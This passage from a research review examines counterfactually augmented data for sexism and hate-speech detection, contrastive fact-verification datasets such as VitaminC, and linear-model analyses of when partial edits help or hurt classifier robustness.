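On out-of-domain posts, construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, particularly at the higher share, and the mixture worked best for hate speech. Sen and colleagues describe the results as mixed. A plausible reason for the difference is that hate speech takes more forms in these data, so edits to identity terms alone cover less of it. Joshi and He found that variety matters in other tasks too.

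### How removing a gender word misleads a classifier

In one pair from the sexism data, the editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". The words "should not commentate" now appear once under each label, so only the gender word helps a classifier tell the labels apart. But the original is sexist because it combines a gender word with a demand for exclusion, and neither part is sexist alone.

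Suppose a classifier gives points for each of the two parts and flags a post when the total passes a threshold. The third post below is invented.

| Post | Right label | Gender word 2 points, exclusion 0 | Gender word 2 points, exclusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Females should not commentate on sport" | Sexist | 2 | 4 |
| "AI should not commentate on sport" | Not sexist | 0 | 2 |
| "Females commentate on sport" | Not sexist | 2 | 2 |

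With the first scoring and a threshold of 1, the classifier gets the original pair right but flags the harmless third post. With the second scoring and a threshold of 3, it gets all three right. Because both scorings get the pair right, training on the pair alone doesn't favor the second. Adding an edit that keeps the gender word and removes the exclusion does favor it, because the first scoring misclassifies that edit. A mixture of edits should therefore lead to fewer false alarms than construct-driven edits alone.

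Training on edits moved the logistic regression weights in the expected direction. The weight of "women" as a sign of sexism rose from 3.67 to 6.08, and that of "woman" rose from 2.39 to 4.31. "People", a natural replacement for "women", became a stronger sign of a non-sexist post, going from −1.97 to −3.37. The model also relied less on topic as a shortcut. Many of the original tweets were complaints about women in sports broadcasting, and editors tended to leave that topic unchanged, so the weight of "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25.

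Sen and colleagues count the larger weights on gender words as progress because they classify these words as core features of sexism. That label is questionable, since most posts that refer to gender are not sexist, even though a post can hardly be sexist without referring to gender. Samory and colleagues had already shown that the shortcut of flagging every text with a gender word scored 0.73 macro F1 on the older Twitter datasets with their original labels.

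Another problem is that editors only made sexist posts non-sexist, never the reverse, so their habits of phrasing appear under one label only. After training on the edits, words such as "adults", "grownups" and "elders" are among the strongest signs of a non-sexist post, presumably because editors put them in place of gender words. Samory and colleagues anticipated this and let edits fill no more than half of the non-sexist class, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

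Editing posts in both directions, from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful, would balance some of these habits, but classifiers would still give too much weight to identity terms. Editors often make a harmless post hateful by adding an identity term, which ties the term to the hateful label as strongly as deleting it from a hateful post does.

### False positives on harmless posts

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured the drawback of training with edits. They selected the out-of-domain tweets that contain a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). They then compared false positive rates (the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags) and false negative rates (the share of harmful posts that it misses). The table gives BERT's results after training on originals only and after training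 with edits.

| Task | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Hate speech | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |

The overall score improves in both tasks because BERT misses far fewer harmful posts. In the sexism test, it catches about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist posts but also wrongly flags about 220 more of the 1,046 harmless ones.

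This looks like a good trade only because half of the test posts are sexist. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts with a gender word, and 1% of them are sexist. At the measured rates, BERT trained on edits would catch 67 of the 100 sexist posts instead of 36. It would also flag about 3,660 harmless posts instead of 1,580, which is about 67 more false alarms for each additional sexist post caught.

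Some of this shift could come from BERT flagging more posts of every kind, which developers can achieve without edited data by lowering a classifier's threshold. But BERT also became somewhat better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. The average of the share of sexist posts caught and the share of harmless posts left alone rose from 60% to 65%. For hate speech, this average rose from 60% to about 67%.

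The training design probably contributes to the false alarms in sexism detection. Edited posts replaced half of the non-sexist originals, some of which must have mentioned women harmlessly. BERT was therefore trained on fewer harmless mentions of women and more posts from which an editor had removed the gender word.

Construct-driven edits generally led to more false positives than other edits. On posts from the sexism dataset itself that contain a gender word, BERT's false positive rate was 0.21 when trained only on originals. When edits made up a fifth of the training data, the rate was 0.25 with a mixture of edits, 0.27 with construct-agnostic edits and 0.29 with construct-driven edits. These differences are small, and the order was less clear on out-of-domain posts. For hate speech, construct-driven edits gave the highest false positive rate on both out-of-domain posts and HateCheck.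 Sen and colleagues recommend a mixture, which had a lower false positive rate than construct-driven edits without reducing F1.

### The exception on HateCheck

The result for hate speech on HateCheck was the opposite. BERT's false positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08, its false negative rate fell from 0.35 to 0.13, and its macro F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.88. This is the largest improvement in any of these comparisons.

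Sen and colleagues found that the harmless posts BERT got right only after training on edits included warm remarks about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that 55% of the hate speech edits change emotional words, which would help BERT learn that a positive remark about a group is harmless. The weights from their 2021 study make this explanation more convincing. If a classifier learns from the original posts that "love" is a sign of hate speech, it will probably mislabel a post with "adore", and edits that change the emotion correct this mistake.

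For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that editing reduces false positives in general. The mistake may come from the way Vidgen and colleagues collected the originals, and HateCheck tests weaknesses similar to those their annotators had in mind. On real tweets with identity terms, the false positive rate rose. Even on HateCheck, it rose for logistic regression, from 0.45 to 0.50.

For sexism, the results on HateCheck agree with those on the tweets. On the part of the test about women, BERT's false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.49. That part has only 136 harmless posts, so the increase is about 23 posts.

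### Edits written by language models

In 2023, Sen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the human editors. They used Polyjuice (built on GPT-2), Flan-T5 (openly available) and ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on equal amounts of data in each case and tested it on HateCheck, three out-of-domain datasets for sexism and four for hate speech.

Human edits gave the best average out-of-domain results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best for sexism. Among the single sources, ChatGPT's edits came second to human edits, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. The average number of tokens changed differed greatly between sources.

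| Editor | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each model for each task without seeing the originals. Across the three models, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits failed to flip the label. For ChatGPT alone, 14% and 42% failed, which implies that the other two models failed roughly 80% of the time.

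ChatGPT sometimes refused when asked to make a harmless post hateful. The researchers' filter missed some of these refusal messages, which then entered the training data with the label "hate". They made up four of the five hate speech edits that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

The study therefore compares human edits that other people had checked with unchecked machine edits. Sen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because much of the appeal of automation is avoiding human work. But some of the advantage of human edits may come from the checking rather than the writing. The models are also old. Current ones would probably flip the label much more reliably, though their refusal rate could be higher or lower than GPT-3.5's.

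The researchers also gave ChatGPT instructions and a few examples and asked it to label the test posts directly. It often beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa models, especially on sexism. But it did poorly on a sexism dataset from 2023, so it may have seen the older test sets during training.

### Results from 2025

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used RoBERTa-large to compare the human sexism edits with edits by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The out-of-domain test uses statements about the workplace.

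| Training method | Original posts | Edited posts | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
| Human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| SALAD, with GPT-4o-mini edits | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 |

The edits only turn sexist posts into non-sexist ones, so all the edited test posts should be non-sexist. RoBERTa-large flagged about half of them as sexist after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8% after training on human edits. On unfamiliar statements, the gain was only 2.1 points, compared with ten for BERT in the 2021 study, though the tests and measures differ. As in natural language inference, training on edits helps far more with other edited text than with new text.

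SALAD did about as well out of domain as human edits. This does not show that GPT-4o-mini edits equally well, because SALAD also masks words that matter little for the label and trains the model to represent an original and its edited version differently. *SALAD* does not report false positives on harmless posts that mention women, and the edited test posts can't be used to measure them because most of the human edits changed the gender words.

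Machine edits again gave uneven results in Dutch. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares several automatic ways of generating counterfactuals for BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT. Two made the model treat social groups more evenly, but examples written by a large language model did not. Overall F1 also rose slightly, though the paper notes that the larger training sets may explain part of the gain.

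Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, argue that hate speech classifiers still generalise poorly, including those trained on the data from Vidgen and colleagues. To address this, they used language models to generate about 364,000 posts in which each group, protected or not, appears equally often under every label, and each insult or threat appears equally often with every group. A group's name therefore carries no information about the label. Construct-driven edits upset this balance. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately included many implausible posts because real abuse pairs particular insults with particular groups.

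In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, to mark threatening phrases. After training on existing posts by people, its F1 score was 73.8% on similar posts but only 56.6% on balanced ones. After training on a similar number of balanced posts, it scored 76.1% on balanced posts and 73.0% on posts by people. Training on balanced posts thus worked almost as well for posts by people as training on such posts directly, although this test measures how well a model finds threats, not how often it flags harmless mentions of a group.

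## Fact verification with contrasting evidence

Calabrese and colleagues balanced their posts so that a group's name no longer predicts the label. Researchers in fact verification similarly paired each claim with one passage that supports it and another that does not. VitaminC, the largest dataset of this kind, gave better results in a size-matched comparison than the edited inference pairs did, although the tests were different.

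A fact verification model takes a claim and a passage of evidence and predicts whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or contains too little information to tell. This is almost the same task as natural language inference, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The right answer depends on what the passage states, even if the passage is false. For example, a passage stating that Magic Johnson played only for the Giants supports the claim that he never played for the Lakers, though he actually played for them for 13 seasons.

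### What the wording of a claim gives away

The best-known dataset for this task, FEVER, has 185,445 claims that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. It chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa was right 61.5% of the time from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence. With only supported and refuted claims, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%.

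Much of this comes from negation, as in SNLI. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 88% for "failed to" and 90% for "yet to". Schuster and colleagues attribute this to how annotators altered true claims to make false ones.

BERT might also have recognised false claims from facts it learned in pretraining, which included Wikipedia. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained an older model on the claims twice. Accuracy was 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so background knowledge seems to add little to the cues in the wording.

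### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which the claim alone is useless. For each original pair, they wrote a new claim and a new passage that have the same relation to each other but state the opposite facts. Combining the old and new sentences gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Refuted |
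| Johnson played for the Lakers | He played only for the Giants | Refuted |
| Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He played only for the Giants | Supported |
| Johnson played for the Lakers | He played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Supported |

Each claim and each passage appears once under each label, so a classifier given only the claim or only the passage scores exactly 50%.

The full test has 956 pairs built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases. Three classifiers trained on FEVER did much worse on the new pairs than on ordinary supported and refuted claims. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, NSMN (the leading system in a FEVER competition) from 81.8% to 58.7%, and ESIM, an older neural network, from 80.8% to 55.9%. The originals were all pairs that NSMN got right, which may exaggerate its drop, but the other two fell further.

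They also tried giving more weight to training claims whose wording points to the wrong label, such as supported claims that contain "did not". This raised accuracy on the new pairs by about three points for BERT and ESIM but lowered it on ordinary FEVER claims. They considered a symmetric training set too expensive to write by hand.

### Building VitaminC from Wikipedia revisions

When a Wikipedia editor updates a figure or corrects a mistake, the old and new sentences are nearly identical but support different claims. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used such edits for many of the passages in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected about 200 million revisions, mostly from popular articles and pages linked from them. A BERT classifier picked out the roughly 305,000 edited sentences most likely to involve a change of fact. Annotators read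 all of these and found such a change in 107,056, or 35%. The rest were mostly rewordings and other changes of form.

A group of 70 native English speakers then wrote and reviewed the claims. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each revision: one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes. For example, an editor raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The new sentence supports the claim that there have been more than 400 cases, and the old one refutes it. Writers were asked to avoid copying exact figures and phrases, so that a model couldn't spot supporting evidence by counting shared words. If a revision only added or removed information, they wrote one claim and labelled one of the two claim-sentence pairs "not enough information".

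This produced 325,724 pairs. Annotators made another 163,180 from FEVER by editing the evidence themselves, much as Schuster and colleagues had done for the symmetric test. These synthetic revisions cover facts that rarely change, such as a person's birthplace. VitaminC has about 489,000 pairs in all.

The researchers checked random samples of the claims every week and asked for corrections. Three other annotators labelled 2,000 finished pairs. Their agreement with the original labels was about the same as for FEVER and SNLI, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier that saw only the claims from real revisions reached 50% accuracy, no better than always answering "supports".

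### Gains on adversarial tests

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on different combinations of datasets. The table gives the results for the larger of two versions. The adversarial claims come from a competition to fool models trained on FEVER. ANLI is an inference dataset that crowdworkers wrote to fool models trained on MNLI and FEVER. The last column shows how often the model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the evidence changed.

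| Training data | Adversarial claims | Symmetric test | ANLI | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 72.6 | 87.1 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| MNLI | 53.5 | 78.7 | 36.4 | 63.4 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 70.0 | 89.8 | 37.7 | 70.4 |
| VitaminC | 82.5 | 94.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 80.9 | 94.8 | 40.3 | 90.9 |
| VitaminC and MNLI | 80.8 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 89.8 |

Training on VitaminC instead of the older datasets produced the paper's headline gains of 10 points on adversarial fact verification and 6 on adversarial inference. Adding VitaminC to FEVER raised accuracy on the adversarial claims by 8.4 points, and adding it to MNLI raised accuracy on ANLI by 3.7. The additions barely affected accuracy on ordinary FEVER and MNLI examples. The best ANLI score is only nine points above guessing, and BERT did no better on ANLI when trained on VitaminC (33.2%) than when trained on FEVER (34.5%).

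The training sets in these comparisons differ in size. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller datasets saw the same examples more often. In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs and varied the share that came from VitaminC. Accuracy on the adversarial claims and the symmetric test rose with that share, so the gain in fact verification does not depend on having more data. Because the experiment used only two labels, it does not show whether size explains the gain on inference, which has three.

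The adversarial claims target models trained on FEVER, but training on other data does not seem to be enough to do well on them, since the model trained only on MNLI scored just 53.5%. Difficult training data does not seem to be enough either, because adding ANLI to FEVER gave about 73%, almost the same as FEVER alone.

The symmetric test is weaker evidence because it was built in nearly the same way as VitaminC's synthetic part. Its scores also vary between papers. BERT trained on FEVER scored 73.6% in the VitaminC paper but 58.3% in 2019, so we can't tell from the larger ALBERT's 87.1% how much of the original problem a stronger model solves.

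Results on ordinary text from another dataset are less clear. The larger ALBERT reached 79% on MNLI after training on VitaminC and only 38% after training on FEVER. For BERT, the figures were 66.7% and 61.9%, a much smaller difference, so the 38% may be specific to one model or training run.

### How VitaminC differs from crowdsourced edits

In VitaminC the claim stays the same while the evidence changes, so telltale wording in the claim appears under more than one label. Editing the claim can instead tie a word to one label, as when crowdworkers inserted "no" to turn an SNLI hypothesis into a contradiction. This difference may explain VitaminC's better results. But half of the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected for inference changed the premise, and training on the full set still gave little or no advantage on MNLI. Changing the evidence or premise is therefore not enough, at least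 in a dataset of that size.

The source of the edits could also matter. Wikipedia's editors made each change for their own reasons, not on a researcher's instructions, so their revisions should contain fewer of the habits that crowdworkers share. They may also include more types of edit, but their variety has limits. In a sample of 100 claims from real revisions, 48 were about quantities, and about 15% of all such claims concern COVID-19. Paid annotators still wrote every claim and also made the synthetic revisions, which account for a third of the pairs.

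Finally, VitaminC is almost 60 times as large as the CAD training set for inference, which has 8,300 pairs. The experiment with 100,000 pairs rules out size as the reason VitaminC beat FEVER, but size could still explain why it did better than CAD. A few thousand pairs from VitaminC might have no advantage over ordinary data.

The studies do not separate these differences. That would require training on real and synthetic revisions separately, with equal numbers of pairs, and comparing both with edits to the claims. The tests would also have to be the same, because VitaminC's clearest gains are on challenge sets, where CAD often helped too.

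### Contrasting pairs made by programs

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) builds such pairs automatically. A language model rewrites a supported claim so that the evidence refutes it, for example by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". If the replaced words also appear in the evidence, a program makes the same substitution there. Combining the two claims with the two passages gives up to three new pairs for each original. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. FM2 consists of claims that people wrote in a game to fool other players.

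| Added to FEVER | FEVER | Symmetric test | Adversarial claims | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrased claims | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| New claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
| New evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |
| All CrossAug pairs | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |

Extra data cannot explain CrossAug's ten-point gain on the symmetric test, because CrossAug enlarged the training set by only 58%, while paraphrasing doubled it and helped less. On the adversarial claims, paraphrasing helped as much as CrossAug, which suggests that contrast was not responsible for the gain there.

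The study also comes closest to comparing edits to claims with edits to evidence. Training on new evidence worked much better than training on new claims on the symmetric test, but the two were about equal on the other challenge sets. The symmetric test pairs each claim with contrasting evidence, so it favours training data that does the same.

Later work extended the approach to harder claims or avoided new data. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) describes automatic edits for claims that require several pieces of evidence, where an edit must also preserve the logical links between those pieces. The method CLEVER trains one model on claims alone and subtracts its output from the output of a model that also receives the evidence. CLEVER beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on claims without the usual cues, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025).

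### Large language models and changed evidence

Researchers still use VitaminC as a test. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses it because it pairs the same claim with evidence on both sides, which FEVER typically lacks. In *Reasoning-CV* (2025), GPT-4o scored 83.4% on VitaminC with two labels and 67.0% when "not enough information" was also an option. The much smaller ALBERT had scored 89% on real revisions in 2021, but it was trained on VitaminC.

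Training on contrasting examples can also change how large models behave. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used a program to make true claims false by changing their numbers. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, labelled 62.8% of the altered claims correctly before fine-tuning and only 8.7% after fine-tuning on unaltered claims. Fine-tuning on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered claims raised accuracy on the altered claims to 97.7%. The model still accepted 93.2% of the true originals, so it had not learned to call everything false.

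GPT-5.4 Pro scored 74.0% without fine-tuning, but this understates its ability. Some altered claims have the number replaced with "#" symbols and are labeled false, though they are arguably just incomplete. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would score about 87%. Fine-tuning also helped only a little on new datasets. Accuracy on Spanish claims was 97.5% with fine-tuning and 96.4% without it, and the difference on a second English dataset was not significant.

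Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, when the right answer was "not enough information". They then removed the sentences the model had cited and measured what share of its original accuracy it lost. A model whose verdicts depend on that evidence should lose all of it. On FEVER, the loss was 99% after this training but only 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference is partly due to the ordinary training data, which contained no examples labelled "not enough information".

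The new behavior carried over to three other datasets, with losses of 92% to 96%, but accuracy with the evidence present did not improve over ordinary fine-tuning. It was within about one point on two of the datasets and fell from 84.5% to 74.9% on the third, which covers claims about climate.

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on VitaminC. The system also generates several answers and uses a separate inference model to choose among them. Accuracy on FEVER rose from 74.5% to 84.7%, but only to 76.2% without that step, so training on VitaminC probably contributed little to the gain.

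Following the evidence is not always desirable, because a search may return a false passage. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models evidence altered to contradict the truth and counted following it as an error. On claims that each model had confidently judged correctly without evidence, DeepSeek-V3 kept the correct verdict 72% of the time and Llama3-8B 30%. Training on VitaminC's synthetic revisions rewards a model for following such evidence, so it would probably lower the model's score on this test.

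## Why editing only some causal features can hurt

When an editor leaves "two" unchanged in the pair about the lady and her two children, the word becomes as uninformative about the label as "horror", even though it is a causal feature. Joshi and He used a small mathematical model to work out when the loss of causal information outweighs the gain from removing shortcuts.

### Three solutions of a linear model

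In the model, each example has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers representing features of the text. The causal features have an average of *y*μᵣ and the spurious features an average of *y*μₛ, where μᵣ and μₛ are fixed vectors for a given kind of text. Each feature's average therefore has opposite signs in positive and negative examples, and individual values vary randomly around it. In new kinds of text, μₛ may change, but μᵣ stays the same.

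The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Joshi and He choose the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between this sum and *y*, and they assume unlimited training data. The best weights *w* then satisfy:

Cov(*x*, *x*) *w* = Cov(*x*, *y*)

The left side describes how the features vary together, and the right side describes how each varies with the label. Let μ be the vector formed by joining μᵣ and μₛ. If the noise is independent with a variance of 1, Cov(*x*, *y*) is μ and Cov(*x*, *x*) is *I* + μμᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix. The solution is *w* = μ / (1 + |μ|²). Each feature gets a weight in proportion to its average, whether it is causal or spurious, because the original data contains nothing that distinguishes the two kinds.

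When editors change every causal feature, Joshi and He represent the edit as a shift of −2*y*μᵣ, which moves the causal features from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. The edited example has the label −*y*, a causal average of −*y*μᵣ and a spurious average that is still *y*μₛ. The causal features agree with the label in both versions, while the spurious features agree with it in the original and disagree in the edited one. The spurious features therefore have zero covariance with both the label and the causal features. Least squares gives them no weight and gives the causal features a weight of μᵣ / (1 + |μᵣ|²), which Joshi and He call the robust solution.

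Kaushik and colleagues similarly argued in their later paper that editing stops noise in a causal feature from shifting weight onto spurious ones. But their model has only one causal feature, so it can't represent an edit that changes only some causal features.

Joshi and He therefore split the causal features into two groups, with averages *y*μ₁ and *y*μ₂, and let editors change only the first. In the example with the children, the first group could be the verb and the second the number. When an edit reverses the label, the second group keeps its original average *y*μ₂, so its covariance with the label is (μ₂ − μ₂) / 2 = 0, as for a spurious feature. The solution is μ₁ / (1 + |μ₁|²) for the edited group and zero for everything else. The classifier ignores the spurious features, but also the second causal group, which it needs.

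### A worked example

Let the noise have variance 1, and let μᵣ and μₛ each have length 1. Let *a* be the squared length of μ₁, which is the share of the causal signal in the edited features. Joshi and He test the classifier on data in which the spurious features are pure noise. They define its error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust solution.

Without edits, the weights are μᵣ/3 on the causal features and μₛ/3 on the spurious ones, whereas the robust solution has μᵣ/2 and zero. The causal weights differ by μᵣ/6, which adds 1/36 to the error through the noise and another 1/36 through the average. The spurious weights differ by μₛ/3, which adds 1/9, for a total error of 1/6.

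With partial edits, the weight on the first group is too large by μ₁(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)), and the weight on the second group is too small by μ₂/2. The same calculation gives an error of (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)). The table also shows accuracy, the share of test examples for which the weighted sum has the right sign.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 76.0% |
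| Originals and edits, *a* = 0.3 | 0.27 | 70.8% |
| Originals and edits, *a* = 0.5 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| Originals and edits, *a* = 0.9 | 0.03 | 82.9% |
| Originals and complete edits | 0 | 84.1% |

Edits that cover 30% of the causal signal make the classifier worse than it would be with no edits, while edits that cover 90% bring it close to the robust solution. The break-even point is *a* = 1/2.

Joshi and He give a different figure. In their Proposition 1, partial edits do worse than no edits whenever *a* is below (1 + √13) / 6, or about 0.767. The discrepancy comes from one term in the squared error they expand in Appendix A, the average product of all the causal features with the edited ones. Both groups depend on the same label, so this product should include a block μ₂μ₁ᵀ. The appendix omits it, although an earlier term in the same equation includes the matching block. Without μ₂μ₁ᵀ, the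 error is 1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*, which gives 0.43 at *a* = 0.3 and 0.07 at *a* = 0.9.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* supports the lower break-even point. It measures how closely a classifier matches the robust solution by the cosine of the angle between their weights. In the worked example, the cosine is 1/√2 without edits and √*a* with partial edits, so the two are equal at *a* = 1/2. The error in the proposition matters only for *a* between 0.5 and 0.767, where the proposition predicts harm and the corrected calculation predicts a benefit. Under both, edits that reach only a small part of the causal signal do harm.

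### When partial edits still pay

The break-even point depends on how strong the shortcut is. If μₛ has a squared length of *s* instead of 1, the same calculation gives *a* = 1 / (1 + *s*). To be worthwhile, edits need to reach only 20% of the causal signal when the shortcut is strong (*s* = 4), but 80% when it is weak (*s* = 0.25).

*Unlock the Potential* uses the other half of this comparison to explain why CAD has worked better for sentiment than for inference. Sentiment depends on relatively few causal features, so an edit is likely to change most of them, whereas an inference label can depend on many. The explanation is plausible, but *a* and *s* are hard to measure in real text, so one can't use the model to tell which side of the break-even point a dataset is on.

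The choice of test data matters even more. Joshi and He assume that the spurious features become uninformative, but in a new source of text they might instead keep their old relation to the label or reverse it. The table gives the accuracy in each case for the same worked example.

| Training data | Shortcut still holds | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
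| Edits, *a* = 0.3 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Complete edits | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If the shortcut still holds, even perfect edits lower accuracy, which fits the losses on ordinary IMDb reviews and on Yelp. If the shortcut reverses, even edits that reach 30% of the causal signal raise accuracy a lot. Challenge sets are closer to the last column than MNLI is, so the model can explain why CAD has looked better on challenge sets.

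An edit also doesn't have to change every causal feature if different edits change different ones. Joshi and He don't work out this case, but their equations cover it. Suppose the two groups of features are equally strong, and half the edits change the first group and half the second. Each group then agrees with the label in three quarters of the examples and disagrees in one quarter, so both keep some weight. Accuracy on the test with an uninformative shortcut is 83.4%, compared with 76.0% when every edit changes the same group. The spurious features get a small negative weight, which slightly lowers accuracy where the old shortcut holds. The problem is therefore mainly that editors all leave the same features unchanged.

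### The same effect under other training methods

*Unlock the Potential* derives the same three solutions for Fisher's linear discriminant, an older method that finds the direction that best separates two classes. Neural classifiers usually train with cross-entropy rather than least squares, and *PairCFR* argues that cross-entropy has the same tendency.

When an original is labeled positive and its edit negative, training raises the classifier's score for the original and lowers it for the edit. A feature that differs between the two versions can help with both. An unedited feature has the same value in each, so increasing its weight moves both scores in the same direction, which improves one prediction and worsens the other. At the start of training, when the classifier gives both versions a probability of one half, these effects cancel exactly. The pair then gives the classifier no reason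 to use the unedited feature, although differences between pairs still might.

### Balancing words that matter only in combination

*Competency Problems* treats a dataset as clean when no single word predicts the label, and examines what kind of editing achieves this. It models bias by assuming that annotators start with balanced examples but reject a share *r* of the negative examples that contain a given word. Of the remaining examples with that word, 1 / (2 − *r*) are positive, which is two thirds when *r* is 0.5.

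Two quantities then describe the editing. The sensitivity *s* (no relation to the *s* above) is how often the label changed among edited texts that contain the word, and *e* is how often the editor inserted the word. The share of these edited texts that are positive is:

(1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)) / (2 − *r*)

This equals one half only if there was no bias to begin with, editors inserted every occurrence of the word, or the label changed exactly half the time. The first case needs no edits and the second is impractical, so *Competency Problems* recommends edits that flip the label about half the time.

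That advice applies when the edited texts are used without the originals. CAD keeps the originals, so the bias cancels if every edit flips the label but leaves the word in place, as in the "horror" example. Edits that flip the label only half the time would be balanced on their own, but adding the originals would bring the share back up to 58% when *r* is 0.5.

Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets fit the formula. Among the BoolQ edits, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and hardly any words had a detectable correlation with the label. The IMDb edits always flipped the label, and their words were about as skewed as those in the original reviews. But the derivation assumes that edits to different words are independent, and *Competency Problems* acknowledges that human edits to real language won't satisfy this assumption.

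By this standard, balancing "two" is a success, whereas Joshi and He count it as a loss. Which view is right depends on whether the classifier can learn how words combine. *Informativeness and Invariance* illustrates this with sentences that join a verb to an adjective, roughly as follows:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |
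| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

If all four are equally common, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the label. A linear classifier that adds up one weight per word can't beat guessing, but a classifier that represents the combination can be right every time. So a weight of zero in the linear model does not prove that a neural network would ignore the feature. In the example with the children, the hypothesis follows only if both the action and the number match the premise. A network that has learned this rule can label the original and the edit correctly while still using the number, although the pair doesn't teach the part of the rule about numbers.

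*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* expresses this distinction as two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A director's name scores low on both, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. In experiments on natural language inference, accuracy still depended on a necessary feature after the data was balanced, and removing such a feature from the classifier's internal representation significantly hurt performance.

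### Features that are hard to learn

Even edits that change the right feature may not be enough. Least squares with unlimited data finds every useful feature, however complicated, but some features may be much harder than others for a neural network to learn. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) tested this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* using sequences of ten numbers. The label depended on a reliable feature, such as whether the same number appeared twice in a row. The shortcut, the presence of the number 2, was much easier to detect.

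The researchers started with 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the shortcut and a reliable feature, and half contained neither, so the shortcut always worked. They then added up to 100,000 counterexamples with only the shortcut and up to 100,000 with only the reliable feature. In all, they trained 1,191 small networks using four reliable features of varying difficulty.

Adding sequences with only the shortcut taught the networks to reject other sequences of that kind, but had no significant effect on their accuracy on sequences with only the reliable feature. For the hardest feature, the networks largely stopped using the shortcut but often failed to replace it with the reliable feature, even when sequences with only the shortcut were as common as those with both.

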